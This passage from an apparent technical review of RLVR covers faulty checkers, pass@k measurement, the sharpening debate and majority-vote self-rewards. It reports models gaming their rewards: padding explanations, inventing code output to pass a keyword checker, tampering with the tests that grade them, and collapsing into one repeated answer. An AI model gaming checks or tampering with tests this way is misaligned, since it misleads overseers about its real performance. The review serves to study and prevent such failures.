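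Reversing all the verdicts in a group reverses all its advantages. If this happens to one group in five, a fifth of the updates point the wrong way and cancel another fifth, leaving 60% of the signal on average. Flipping the verdicts on individual rollouts does more harm. If a model gets all eight answers in a group right, reversing every verdict produces no update because the rewards are still equal, but flipping one verdict gives a correct answer an advantage of −2.65. Qwen3-8B's best score was 0.900 with no noise, 0.891 with 10% of groups flipped, and 0.864 with 10% of individual rollouts flipped.

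The paper's conclusions are more limited than its title suggests. With so few runs, the true loss at 20% noise could be as large as 2.9 points, and the researchers say their results don't establish a general threshold.

Other experiments found both higher and lower tolerance for wrong rewards. Lv and colleagues, whose results Gupta and Joshi include, reversed the rewards for 40% of maths questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. In runs with a fixed length, a KL penalty and no clipping, El Mansouri and colleagues recorded losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

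### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Real checkers fail systematically on certain formats, words or kinds of mistake, and a model that happens to produce one of these gets rewarded for it. Reward hacking is raising the measured reward in ways that don't serve the intended task, or that harm it.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added errors to an exact checker for sums with several decimal numbers. With the exact checker, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. Random errors delayed this improvement. A checker that rejected correct answers in a common format also only delayed it, because the models soon learned to avoid that format. Even rejecting every answer in English caused only a longer delay, and one model switched to Chinese.

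Deliberately introduced false positives did lasting harm. One checker accepted answers that were merely close. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the model wrote, and learning stopped. The false-positive rate had risen to nearly 1, so J had fallen to nearly 0. J therefore explains this result, provided it is measured repeatedly during training.

Another checker accepted any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was a polite opening, the model added it to otherwise ordinary working and levelled off at 64.3% accuracy. When the word was the name of a programming language, the model began to write imitation code and make up the output, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%. J can't explain this collapse, because the theory behind it assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass. Under that assumption, a model gets worse only if J falls below zero, which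 could not happen here because the checker never rejected a correct answer. But careful arithmetic was rewarded only when it was right, while imitation code was always rewarded, so the model stopped doing the arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues traced the difference to how often the model already produces the pattern and whether outputs with the pattern are better or worse than its average output. Both can be measured before training. Frequent patterns led to collapse when they went with bad answers and to a plateau when they went with good ones, while rare patterns that went with bad answers died out. The checker's overall error rate predicted the outcome poorly. When the researchers halved the range of accepted near misses so that it covered only one side of the correct answer, the checker began with fewer false positives, but the model ended up worse.

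Mahmoud and colleagues observed reward hacking that they had not planted. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and examined the criteria that the judge newly credited from one checkpoint to the next. The share of these new credits that the panel unanimously rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65% by the end, and in science it rose from 63% to 75%. The judge's scores kept rising while the panel's levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, between 15% and 21% of new medical credits were wrong, with no upward trend. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as crediting a two-part criterion when the response covered only one part, but the weaker judge made about seven times as many.

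A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers may poorly predict how well it works in training. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small judge to recognise more correct answers. It scored better than the original on their test set, but the policy learned to exploit it. Around step 450 of training, its rewards diverged from a stronger model's verdicts.

### A faulty checker beside an exact one

In most such studies, the true score is itself an estimate from a better judge or a longer set of tests. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where the true score can be computed exactly for every rollout. A set of rules decides whether a software agent may take an action, and the model has to name the factors behind the decision. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can work out which factors mattered and score the explanation for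 accuracy and completeness. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with various faulty checkers, while the exact checker scored every rollout without affecting training. The true score started at 0.731. Where a table cell has two numbers, they come from separate runs.

| Checker used for training | True score at the end | Steps with no update |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
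| Lacks one of the rules | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Judging model | 0.865 | 26 |
| Misreads each factor 5% of the time | 0.821 | 0 |
| Misreads each factor 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 | 0, 0 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.714 | 137 |
| Ignores irrelevant factors | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |

The checker in the last row tested only whether the named factors were enough to justify the decision, and the model learned to pad its explanations. In the first of the two runs, the checker's score on new situations reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The model learned almost nothing from the checker that scored only the decision, because nearly every rollout got the decision right. In 137 of 150 steps, all the rewards in each group were equal. The checker that lacked a rule gave many wrong scores but usually ranked better explanations above worse ones, and GRPO relies mostly on ranking.

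That suggests a test to run before training. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote sample explanations of known quality and counted how often each checker preferred the worse of two. The decision-only checker did so 50.4% of the time, no better than a coin toss, and the checker that ignored padding did so 20.8% of the time. Across the runs, the loss in true score followed

loss ≈ β × s × u,

where s is the rate of wrong preferences and u is the share of steps that produce an update. The constant β was 1.81 for checkers that scored too generously and 0.77 for those that scored too harshly. Generous errors again did more damage than harsh ones, and they did so in a second implementation as well. The size of the loss did not carry over. The checker that ignored padding cost about 0.22 in the original set-up and between 0.02 and 0.10 in ten further runs, and the researchers could not find out why.

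In the table, a checker that randomly misread each factor 15% of the time left the model worse than it had been before training, and did about as much harm as the checker that the model learned to exploit. With ten factors to read, that error rate affects about 80% of explanations.

### Inherited or learned

A model may learn to hack its reward before reinforcement learning begins. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) set up a task in which a model could tamper with the tests that graded it. They first fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from another model, of which 1.2%, fewer than 200, showed tampering. Two of the six models, both from the Qwen family, then began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. At the peak, 80% to 90% of their rollouts involved hacking, and their real performance collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B barely hacked even after seeing the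 examples. Without the fine-tuning, two of eight models learned to hack. In some models, such habits also affect unrelated behaviour.

In theory, reinforcement learning need not make an inherited habit worse. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, start from the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty, which is

p*(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β),

where p is the starting model. Two answers with the same reward keep the same odds relative to each other. Training therefore raises the total probability of accepted answers, but the share of them that are wrong stays where it was.

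Actual training departs from this because all problems share the same parameters. Accepting a wrong answer on one problem makes the model more likely to give it, but rejecting the same answer on other problems makes the model less likely to give it. Li and colleagues tested this by training a tiny model on 64 single-digit multiplications. Their checker accepted one particular wrong answer per problem, which kept the false-positive rate constant, and they varied how many problems shared that wrong answer. At the start, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer passed on only one problem, training cut the share to 2.5%. When all 64 problems accepted the same one, the share ended at 16% on average, with wide variation between runs. Whether hacking rose above its starting level depended on the learning rate, but it was higher with widely shared errors at every setting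 where training was stable.

### Is an imperfect checker good enough?

Plesner et al. and Lv et al. found that models tolerate a good deal of error, but Zhu and Kang called noisy data "destructive" in the title of a 2026 paper, and Egashira et al. saw complete collapse. Gupta and Joshi argue that the kind of error explains most of this conflict. Models tolerated random flips but collapsed when the errors were false positives that they could learn to trigger.

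That explains many results, but some fit neither description. Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong ones. No single trick lets a model exploit such errors across problems, yet average accuracy fell steadily, by 1.5 points with 10% of the labels wrong and by 9.8 with all of them wrong. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, found the opposite with the thin unit tests of a standard programming dataset, whose errors are systematic but which the model didn't learn to exploit. Compared with stricter tests, the thin tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2, and the hacking did not grow over 800 steps.

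Whether an error is exploitable also depends on the model. One of Arunkumar and colleagues' models lost almost nothing when trained with the checker that ignored padding, but it began exploiting the checker once they gave the model a better starting point. A developer therefore can't assume that errors found harmless in one inspection will stay harmless as the policy improves.

One result doesn't fit the theory of random errors. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, for which J is zero, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about why Qwen improved. The benchmark may have been in its pretraining data, or GRPO's clipping may have strengthened existing behaviours that happened to help. The result matters for the whole field because 44 of the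 46 training studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed used a Qwen model.

A good first question to ask about a checker is whether its errors are random or exploitable. The evidence does not establish a safe error rate, and a checker with few false positives on the model's current outputs can still ruin a long training run.

### Remedies

Many errors are easy to fix at the source. Stripping stray punctuation would remove most of the failures in one of the programs Xin tested. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task before training and found that repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of the wrongly rewarded solutions. Which errors are repaired matters as well as how many. In Li and colleagues' multiplication task, models trained after different repairs that removed equally many errors differed in accuracy by up to 38 points. The more effective repairs targeted wrong answers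 that the model was already giving on many problems. Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacking inherited from fine-tuning data by keeping only the examples that had really solved the task.

A second checker can also correct some of the first one's errors. Huang and colleagues used a program as the first checker and sent only the answers it rejected to a small judging model. Average accuracy on maths benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 57.3%, and training took 25.7% longer. The judge was an ordinary model rather than their fine-tuned judge, which had been hacked.

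A developer who knows a checker's error rates can correct the update for them. In one experiment with planted false negatives, such a correction raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2%, but with real checkers it raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 2.8 points. It failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong labels, and nobody has tried it on errors that a model can exploit.

Training judges on the inputs that fooled them can reduce their errors. *AdvJudge-Zero*, another paper in Gupta and Joshi's review, reports that this cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42, but a new search still found inputs that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. Only seven of the 58 studies tested any defence against exploitable errors during actual training, and each of those seven used one task or a few models.

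A better judge can't fix a bad rubric. Under the stronger of Mahmoud and colleagues' two judges, the panel agreed that the trained model met more of the rubric's criteria. But when strong judges compared whole responses without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model's responses were more complete, but also longer and less accurate, and the rubrics barely covered either fault.

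Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that monitoring the training record alone cannot reveal false positives, the wrong answers that a checker accepts. The same checker could give the same verdicts in two cases, one in which every accepted answer is correct and one in which some are wrong. The model would train in the same way in both, so the records would match. Only outside information about correctness can separate the two cases.

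An exact checker that is impractical to run at every step can still supply some of that information. When Egashira and colleagues used theirs at one step in ten, training runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. They had to use it at one step in two to prevent collapse, and the models mostly kept producing the planted pattern alongside correct work.

Moya and colleagues instead check a sample of the accepted answers. Their method adjusts each update to make the wrong answers found in the sample less likely, without slowing the rise in total acceptance. They tested it on a half-billion-parameter model that had to rewrite a string of digits, with a checker that looked at only the last two. The model's fine-tuning examples included wrong answers that this checker would accept, and each prompt contained one as a hint. Ordinary GRPO ended with 99.4% of answers accepted but only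 2.2% correct. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers brought the share of correct answers to 95.2%. The audits in that experiment were always right, which most developers can't count on outside a toy task.

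## Whether training adds abilities or makes existing ones reliable

Even a checker that never makes mistakes can only reward what the model writes. Since 2025, researchers have debated how much this limits RLVR. Some argue that training only makes a model produce more often what it could already produce, an effect known as sharpening, while others argue that training can reach solutions the starting model could not.

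The phrase "could already produce" is ambiguous because a language model gives some probability to every possible text. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the model gets each step right 10% of the time. It will write the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts. If practice on easier problems raises the chance of each right step to 90%, the model succeeds 35% of the time. The original model could already take each step, but in practice nobody could have obtained the whole solution from it. The dispute is therefore partly about how rare a solution must be before it counts as missing, and partly about whether practice on solvable problems carries over to unsolved ones.

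### Pass@k

Researchers usually test whether training adds abilities by giving each model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For example, a model that solves a problem in 2% of samples has about an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 samples. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring which problems the model can solve at all.

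To reduce noise, researchers draw n samples, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. They then calculate what share of all possible sets of k samples would contain a correct answer:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two correct answers in ten samples, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

A hypothetical test has two problems. Before training, a model solves one of them 30% of the time and the other 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Pass@1 rises from 16% to 45%, but pass@100 falls from 93% to 50%. On a graph of pass@k against k, the trained model's curve starts higher, but the original model's curve overtakes it as k grows.

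Researchers read such a crossing as evidence of sharpening. If the lead at k = 1 disappears at large k, most of it must have come from problems that the original model already solved occasionally. The curves for a single problem can't cross, because the model with the higher success rate scores higher at every k, so a crossing also means that training made some problems harder for the model. But the crossing is a net result across problems, and a model that learned to solve three new problems and lost the ability to solve four others would produce the same crossing.

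### The 2025 result

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the debate with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, which compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and drew up to 1,024 samples per problem (k). The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the original models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level technical problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about nine points at k = 128.

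The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 olympiad-style problems. On similar problems held back for testing, the results were:

| GRPO steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the accuracy gain came in the first 150 steps, with almost no drop in pass@256. Over the next 300 steps, accuracy rose another three points, but pass@256 fell by more than four.

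On AIME 2024, a trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, all of them among the 23 that the original model solved. The original model also gave the trained model's solutions high probability, though that test covered only two problems. Five other update rules gave results similar to GRPO's. However, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its starting model at every number of attempts, k. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation from a teacher can add new ways of reasoning, but that RLVR as then practised could not.

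Later work found the same pattern elsewhere. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterwards, and found that the untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports large gains from RLVR on a single problem, which can hardly have taught the model much mathematics. On factual questions, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that the trained models' lead narrowed as k approached 256, as one would expect if training made stored facts easier to retrieve without adding new ones.

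### Is large k a fair measure?

A model given many attempts can reach a right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were five of six and four of six. The original model also overtook the trained one on programming problems as attempts increased, and a guess almost never passes a full set of tests. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain the result, although the AIME check is very small.

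Failure at large k is harder to interpret. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level, so whether a problem counts as "unsolved" depends on how many attempts the model gets.

Part of the lost coverage may come from the sampling settings. Yue and colleagues' sampler ignored the least likely tokens, up to 5% of the probability at each step, so it always picked a token once training had pushed that token's probability above 95%. But when the researchers raised the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as varied as the original model's, its coverage was still lower.

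Pass@256 is also a poor guide to usefulness, because a user without a checker has to find the correct answer among 256. For that user, a rise in pass@1 from 10% to 28% is a real gain in ability, even if pass@256 stays flat or falls.

### Longer training and a curriculum

One reply is that the runs were too short or explored too little. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps with 16 rollouts per problem. Another 134 hours of the same training raised its maths score from 61.7 to 62.0. With 512 rollouts per problem instead, it reached 62.9 in 123 hours and 63.0 in 174. More rollouts got the model past its plateau, but only slightly. The scores measure accuracy on a single attempt, so they don't show whether the model can now solve problems that were previously beyond it.

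The model that reinforcement learning starts from may matter more than how long the training runs. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to an unfinished base model and raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the researchers first fine-tuned the same model on worked solutions, this raised pass@32, and reinforcement learning then lowered it slightly.

GRPO learns nothing from groups in which every rollout fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (June 2026) address this problem in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They sampled each training problem 256 times to find the limit of what the model could solve. They picked 20 to 43 problems near that limit, had a teacher model write solutions, and fine-tuned the model on those solutions. They then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty, and repeated the cycle three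 times.

Across five models of seven or eight billion parameters and three maths benchmarks, the curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The original models left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts. The curriculum-trained models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 problems that the originals had solved.

This is good evidence that training can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning did so here. The model also learned from an outside teacher's solutions, and even Yue and colleagues accept that a teacher can add abilities. Cai and colleagues don't report a model trained on those solutions alone, so we can't tell how much reinforcement learning contributed. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. Qwen2.5-7B solved 17.7% of MATH-500 problems on the first attempt in this study,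 compared with 34.5% in Yue and colleagues' tests. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to finish an answer in the expected form.

The effect of plain RLVR also varied widely around its average. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B's pass@256 on MATH-500 by 18 points, but it raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, more than the curriculum did. The Qwen3-8B result is evidence against the claim that RLVR never widens coverage.

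### Which decisions training changed

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (October 2026) intervened on Qwen3-4B-Base, before any GRPO training, as it wrote. They used 120 AIME problems and also a GRPO-trained version of the model. The training had raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%.

In the main experiment, the trained and untrained models read the same unfinished answer and each ranked the possible next tokens. The untrained model sampled as usual unless their top choices differed, in which case the software inserted the trained model's choice. These insertions occurred at only about 4% of positions but recovered 90.5% of the gain from training.

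The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the untrained model to start with that word recovered 35% of the gain from training. The ability behind that part of the gain was plainly there before training. Later choices in the answer contributed more, and simple rules could not imitate them. For example, the trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but when the researchers forced "Wait" into the untrained model's answers at fixed points, accuracy fell to 4.5%. The trained model had apparently learned when to stop and check, along with many ordinary choices of wording.

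The researchers also tested literal sharpening by making the untrained model's likely outputs even likelier, without using any information about correctness. This recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from training on MATH-500, depending on the model, and brought no consistent gain on AIME. Training therefore does more than make likely outputs likelier. This result is still consistent with Yue and colleagues' claim that the checker selects among solutions the model can already write.

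With up to 512 samples per problem, the familiar crossing appeared, but the mixture of the two models behaved differently:

| Attempts per problem | Untrained model | Trained model | Untrained model with borrowed tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

At 256 attempts, the mixture's lead over the trained model is statistically significant, but its lead over the untrained model falls just short of significance. So the trained model's choices can be valuable even where its coverage is no better than the untrained model's. Zhang and colleagues add that no finite number of samples can determine which solutions a model can write, and that their mixture doesn't show that training created new solutions.

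### Why the answers become less varied

When each model answered the same AIME problem 16 times, the untrained model produced 15.6 different openings on average and the trained model produced 3.2. Some loss of variety is harmless, since a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different wrong answers, but it is harmful when correct but unusual answers disappear.

The reward is indifferent between two correct methods, but the update isn't. Suppose a model uses a common correct method 40% of the time, a rare correct method 5% of the time, and otherwise fails. In a simplified model that treats each method as a single choice, Plyusov and colleagues give the change in a method's score as proportional to

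probability × (reward − average reward).

The average reward here is 0.45, so the common method's score rises by 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.22 and the rare method's by 0.05 × 0.55 = 0.0275. Both methods are correct, but the common one's score rises eight times as fast. In the next round its lead is larger, and its score rises faster still. Groups of samples that don't include the rare method widen the gap further.

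Reduced variety among solutions to the same problem explains only part of the drop in pass@k. Plyusov and colleagues also trained models on mazes with only one correct route, and pass@k still dropped early in training. The same parameters serve every maze, so training on some mazes can make the model worse at solving others.

### Rewarding rare answers and a spread of answers

F-GRPO, the variant that gives less weight to problems the model already solves often, is one remedy. Plyusov and colleagues compared it with several others on Qwen2.5-7B. The last column shows the average score on tests of instruction following, logic and science.

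| Training | Maths, pass@1 | Maths, pass@256 | Other tests, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9% | 70.5% | 70.7% |
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% | 67.3% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% | 55.9% |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% | 61.7% |
| Groups of 8, extra reward for unlikely correct answers | 37.1% | 69.1% | 61.7% |
| Groups of 8, KL penalty | 37.2% | 72.0% | 60.0% |
| Groups of 8, differential smoothing (spreads probability over correct answers) | 37.7% | 73.8% | 68.3% |
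| F-GRPO, groups of 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% | 63.3% |

These figures weaken the stronger version of the sharpening claim. Plain GRPO with groups of two more than tripled single-attempt accuracy in maths and still beat the untrained model at 256 attempts. So common training settings, including the groups of eight that Yue and colleagues used, are part of the reason untrained models overtake trained ones when given many attempts. But on the other tests, every trained version did worse than the untrained model at 256 attempts. The KL penalty also had inconsistent effects. It raised pass@256 here, but in Yue and colleagues' experiments it left pass@1 about the same and sharply lowered pass@128.

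Another remedy is to train the model to give several answers at once, as Puri and colleagues did in their work on confidence, but to reward it only for the number of correct answers. If a problem has only one right answer, this trains the model directly on pass@k. In programming, the researchers had Qwen3-8B write three programs in one response. On average 1.35 of the three were correct, compared with 0.98 in three separate responses from a model trained the ordinary way, and the first program was right 49% of the time instead of 29%. In medical diagnosis, however, the first answer again became less accurate, so training for a spread of answers can reduce accuracy for a user who reads only one.

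### Larger models and longer tasks

Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than ten billion parameters, but the pattern also appears in somewhat larger ones. In *What Broke & Why*, training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. However, large models write correct answers to harder problems, which gives the checker more to select from, so results from small models may understate what training can achieve.

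In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model without first showing it worked examples. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. The researchers describe this as a phase of discovery followed by a longer phase of sharpening, which would make both sides partly right. However, pass@1024 also has to level off once a model has solved nearly every problem on a test, and by the end of this first stage of training the model was answering 84% of AIME 2026 problems correctly on a single attempt. The researchers also describe discovery as unlocking "dormant pathways", which is close to the sharpening side's view.

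The strongest evidence that training adds abilities comes from agents, models that take many actions in a row, but some of it is weaker than it looks. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent did better in two attempts than its starting model did in sixteen, and treats this as evidence that training did more than make existing abilities reliable. But greater reliability alone could produce this result. If training raised the success rate from 5% to 50%, the trained model would succeed at least once in two attempts 75% of the time, while the starting model would succeed at least once in sixteen attempts only 56% of the time.

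*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) is more persuasive, because the trained agents stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew. This held for three update rules and several models, on tasks including a grid game and multi-turn programming. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that late training can improve results over many attempts even when average reward is flat. Over the last 150 of 1,000 training steps, the share of one class of tasks that the agent solved within 64 attempts rose from 78% to 81%.

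Task length is a plausible explanation. An agent that has to get many steps right is like the model with the ten-step solution. Before training, it may complete the whole task so rarely that no practical number of attempts would include a success, even though it sometimes gets each step right.

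## Rewards that come from the model's own judgement

A checker needs something to check against, such as a stored answer, a set of tests or a formal statement. Many questions have no answer key, and for some nobody knows the answer. Developers can still get a reward by looking at whether the model's answers agree with each other, asking the model to mark its own work, or rewriting the task so that an ordinary text contains the answer.

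### Agreement among answers

A majority-vote reward, also called a self-consistency reward, uses the most common final answer in a group of rollouts in place of the stored answer. Rollouts that match it earn 1 and the rest earn 0. The most common answer is right more often than a single answer because a model that can do a sum tends to get the same number every time, while its mistakes tend to vary.

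Suppose a model answers a problem 16 times. Ten rollouts share one wrong result, four reach the right one, and two go wrong in other ways. GRPO would then assign these advantages:

| Final answer | Rollouts | Advantage with an answer key | Advantage with a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common wrong answer | 10 | −0.58 | +0.77 |
| Right answer | 4 | +1.73 | −1.29 |
| Other wrong answers | 2 | −0.58 | −1.29 |

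Training on the vote's rewards makes the model more likely to repeat the common mistake and less likely to give the right answer. If the ten matching rollouts had been right, the vote would have given the same rewards as the answer key.

A false majority also reinforces itself. When 15 of the 16 rollouts share the wrong answer, the one correct rollout has an advantage of −3.87, while each wrong one gets only +0.26. *JURY-RL* (2026) points out that the penalty for disagreeing grows as a false consensus nears unanimity. When all 16 agree, the updates stop, and the right answer has disappeared from the sample. The "extinction" in the title of *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) refers to this loss.

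If each problem is considered separately, voting can only make the model's most common answer more common. If that answer is right on 70% of problems, accuracy on a single attempt can rise to 70%, and the model ends up consistently giving a wrong answer on the other 30%.

### Early gains, then collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote rewards, using 32 rollouts per problem. They used three training sets: 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 from past AIME competitions, and the 17,398 harder problems used by the DAPO team. For comparison, they ran the same training with true answers instead of majority votes, and they tested every model on competition problems outside the training sets.

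At its peak, the model trained by voting was roughly twice as accurate as the starting model, whichever problem set it trained on. With the MATH and AIME problems, it matched the best accuracy that training on true answers achieved. With the DAPO problems, it peaked at about 75% of that level between steps 400 and 600 and then got much worse, while the model trained on true answers kept improving. Accuracy also collapsed when training on MATH continued for more than two passes.

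As accuracy fell, the reward suddenly jumped, and so did the KL divergence from the starting model. The model had begun to write nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer to almost every question. This maximises the reward, because if a model always gives the same answer, its answers always agree with each other.

The researchers found three ways to avoid or delay the collapse. The first was to stop training early. Accuracy peaked at about the same step on every test, so a validation set of 1% of the DAPO problems, with their true answers, was enough to decide when to stop. The second was to take the votes once, from the original model, and keep those labels fixed, which kept training stable and gave similar accuracy. The last was to train on only the easiest third of the problems, identifiable by how strongly the model's answers agreed. Training did not collapse in three passes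 over this subset, and accuracy was comparable to that from training on the full set with true answers.

The number of problems also matters. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model settled on an answer to each and the updates shrank toward zero without a collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which training was stable with 128 problems or fewer but consistently led to reward hacking with 512 or more. In its own experiments, removing the part of the update shared across problems prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it caused collapse again.

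### Why wrong votes often cancel out

Looking at each problem separately explains the collapse poorly and does not explain some of the success. Training on majority votes can make the majority answer more accurate, which should be impossible if training on each problem only reinforces that problem's existing majority answer.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, trace this to the parameters that all problems share. They estimate that in batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own rollouts account for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it, and the rest comes from the other problems. Unrelated mistakes mostly cancel while the updates from right answers add up, so wrong votes do little harm unless many of them push the model in the same direction.

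The researchers measured this on five models by taking the cosine of the angle between the update from majority votes and the update from true answers. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. After correcting for sampling noise, it was 1 within the margin of error on all five models. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the true verdicts also left the direction unchanged. But when the researchers reversed 20% of the verdicts by failing the longest correct answers and passing the shortest wrong ones, the cosine fell to 0.29. At 31% it was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the right answers.

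They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps. The model's majority answer was initially wrong on 66 hard test problems, none of which was a training target. Training on votes corrected 13 of them, about three times as many as resampling alone would have. Training on true answers raised the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 attempts on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, while training on votes raised it to only 77.2%. The votes' errors accumulated slightly faster from step to step than random errors would have. The runs were short and used one model from the Qwen family, whose models sometimes improve even with random rewards.

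So voting works only if the majority is usually right and the wrong majorities differ from problem to problem. A widespread misconception breaks the second condition, and so does a habit of giving the same answer to every problem.

Wilson and colleagues also found that fixed labels from the starting model gave much less of the true update than fresh votes, even though the two were almost equally accurate. Shafayat and colleagues saw no such disadvantage over longer runs, where fixed labels also prevented collapse. Fresh votes may be better for short runs and fixed labels for long ones, but nobody has compared them directly at both lengths.

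### Learning to check and learning to solve

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. For example, factoring a large number is hard, but multiplying the factors to confirm them is simple. If a model can recognise mistakes that it can't yet avoid, its judgements contain information that its answers lack.

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how the skills of solving problems and checking solutions affect each other. They trained three Qwen2.5 models on the DAPO problems for 1,000 steps. One copy of each model earned rewards for solving problems, and another only for judging whether its own solutions were correct. They then tested how well the models solved problems from six maths benchmarks and how well they checked another model's solutions.

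| Model size (parameters) | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to check | Checking, untrained | Checking, trained to solve | Checking, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained only on checking solved about as many problems as models trained on solving, and used fewer tokens. The largest used about a quarter as many. Training on solving did little to improve checking in the smallest model and made it worse in the middle one. In the largest model, it improved checking almost as much as training on checking did, an exception the researchers leave out of their summary. Alternating between the two kinds of training raised the largest model's solving accuracy to 40.3%.

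However, the reward for these models depended on stored answers, which determined whether each verdict was right. The experiment shows that checking is a useful skill to train, but not that a model's unaided verdicts are good enough to train on.

### Training on the model's own verdicts

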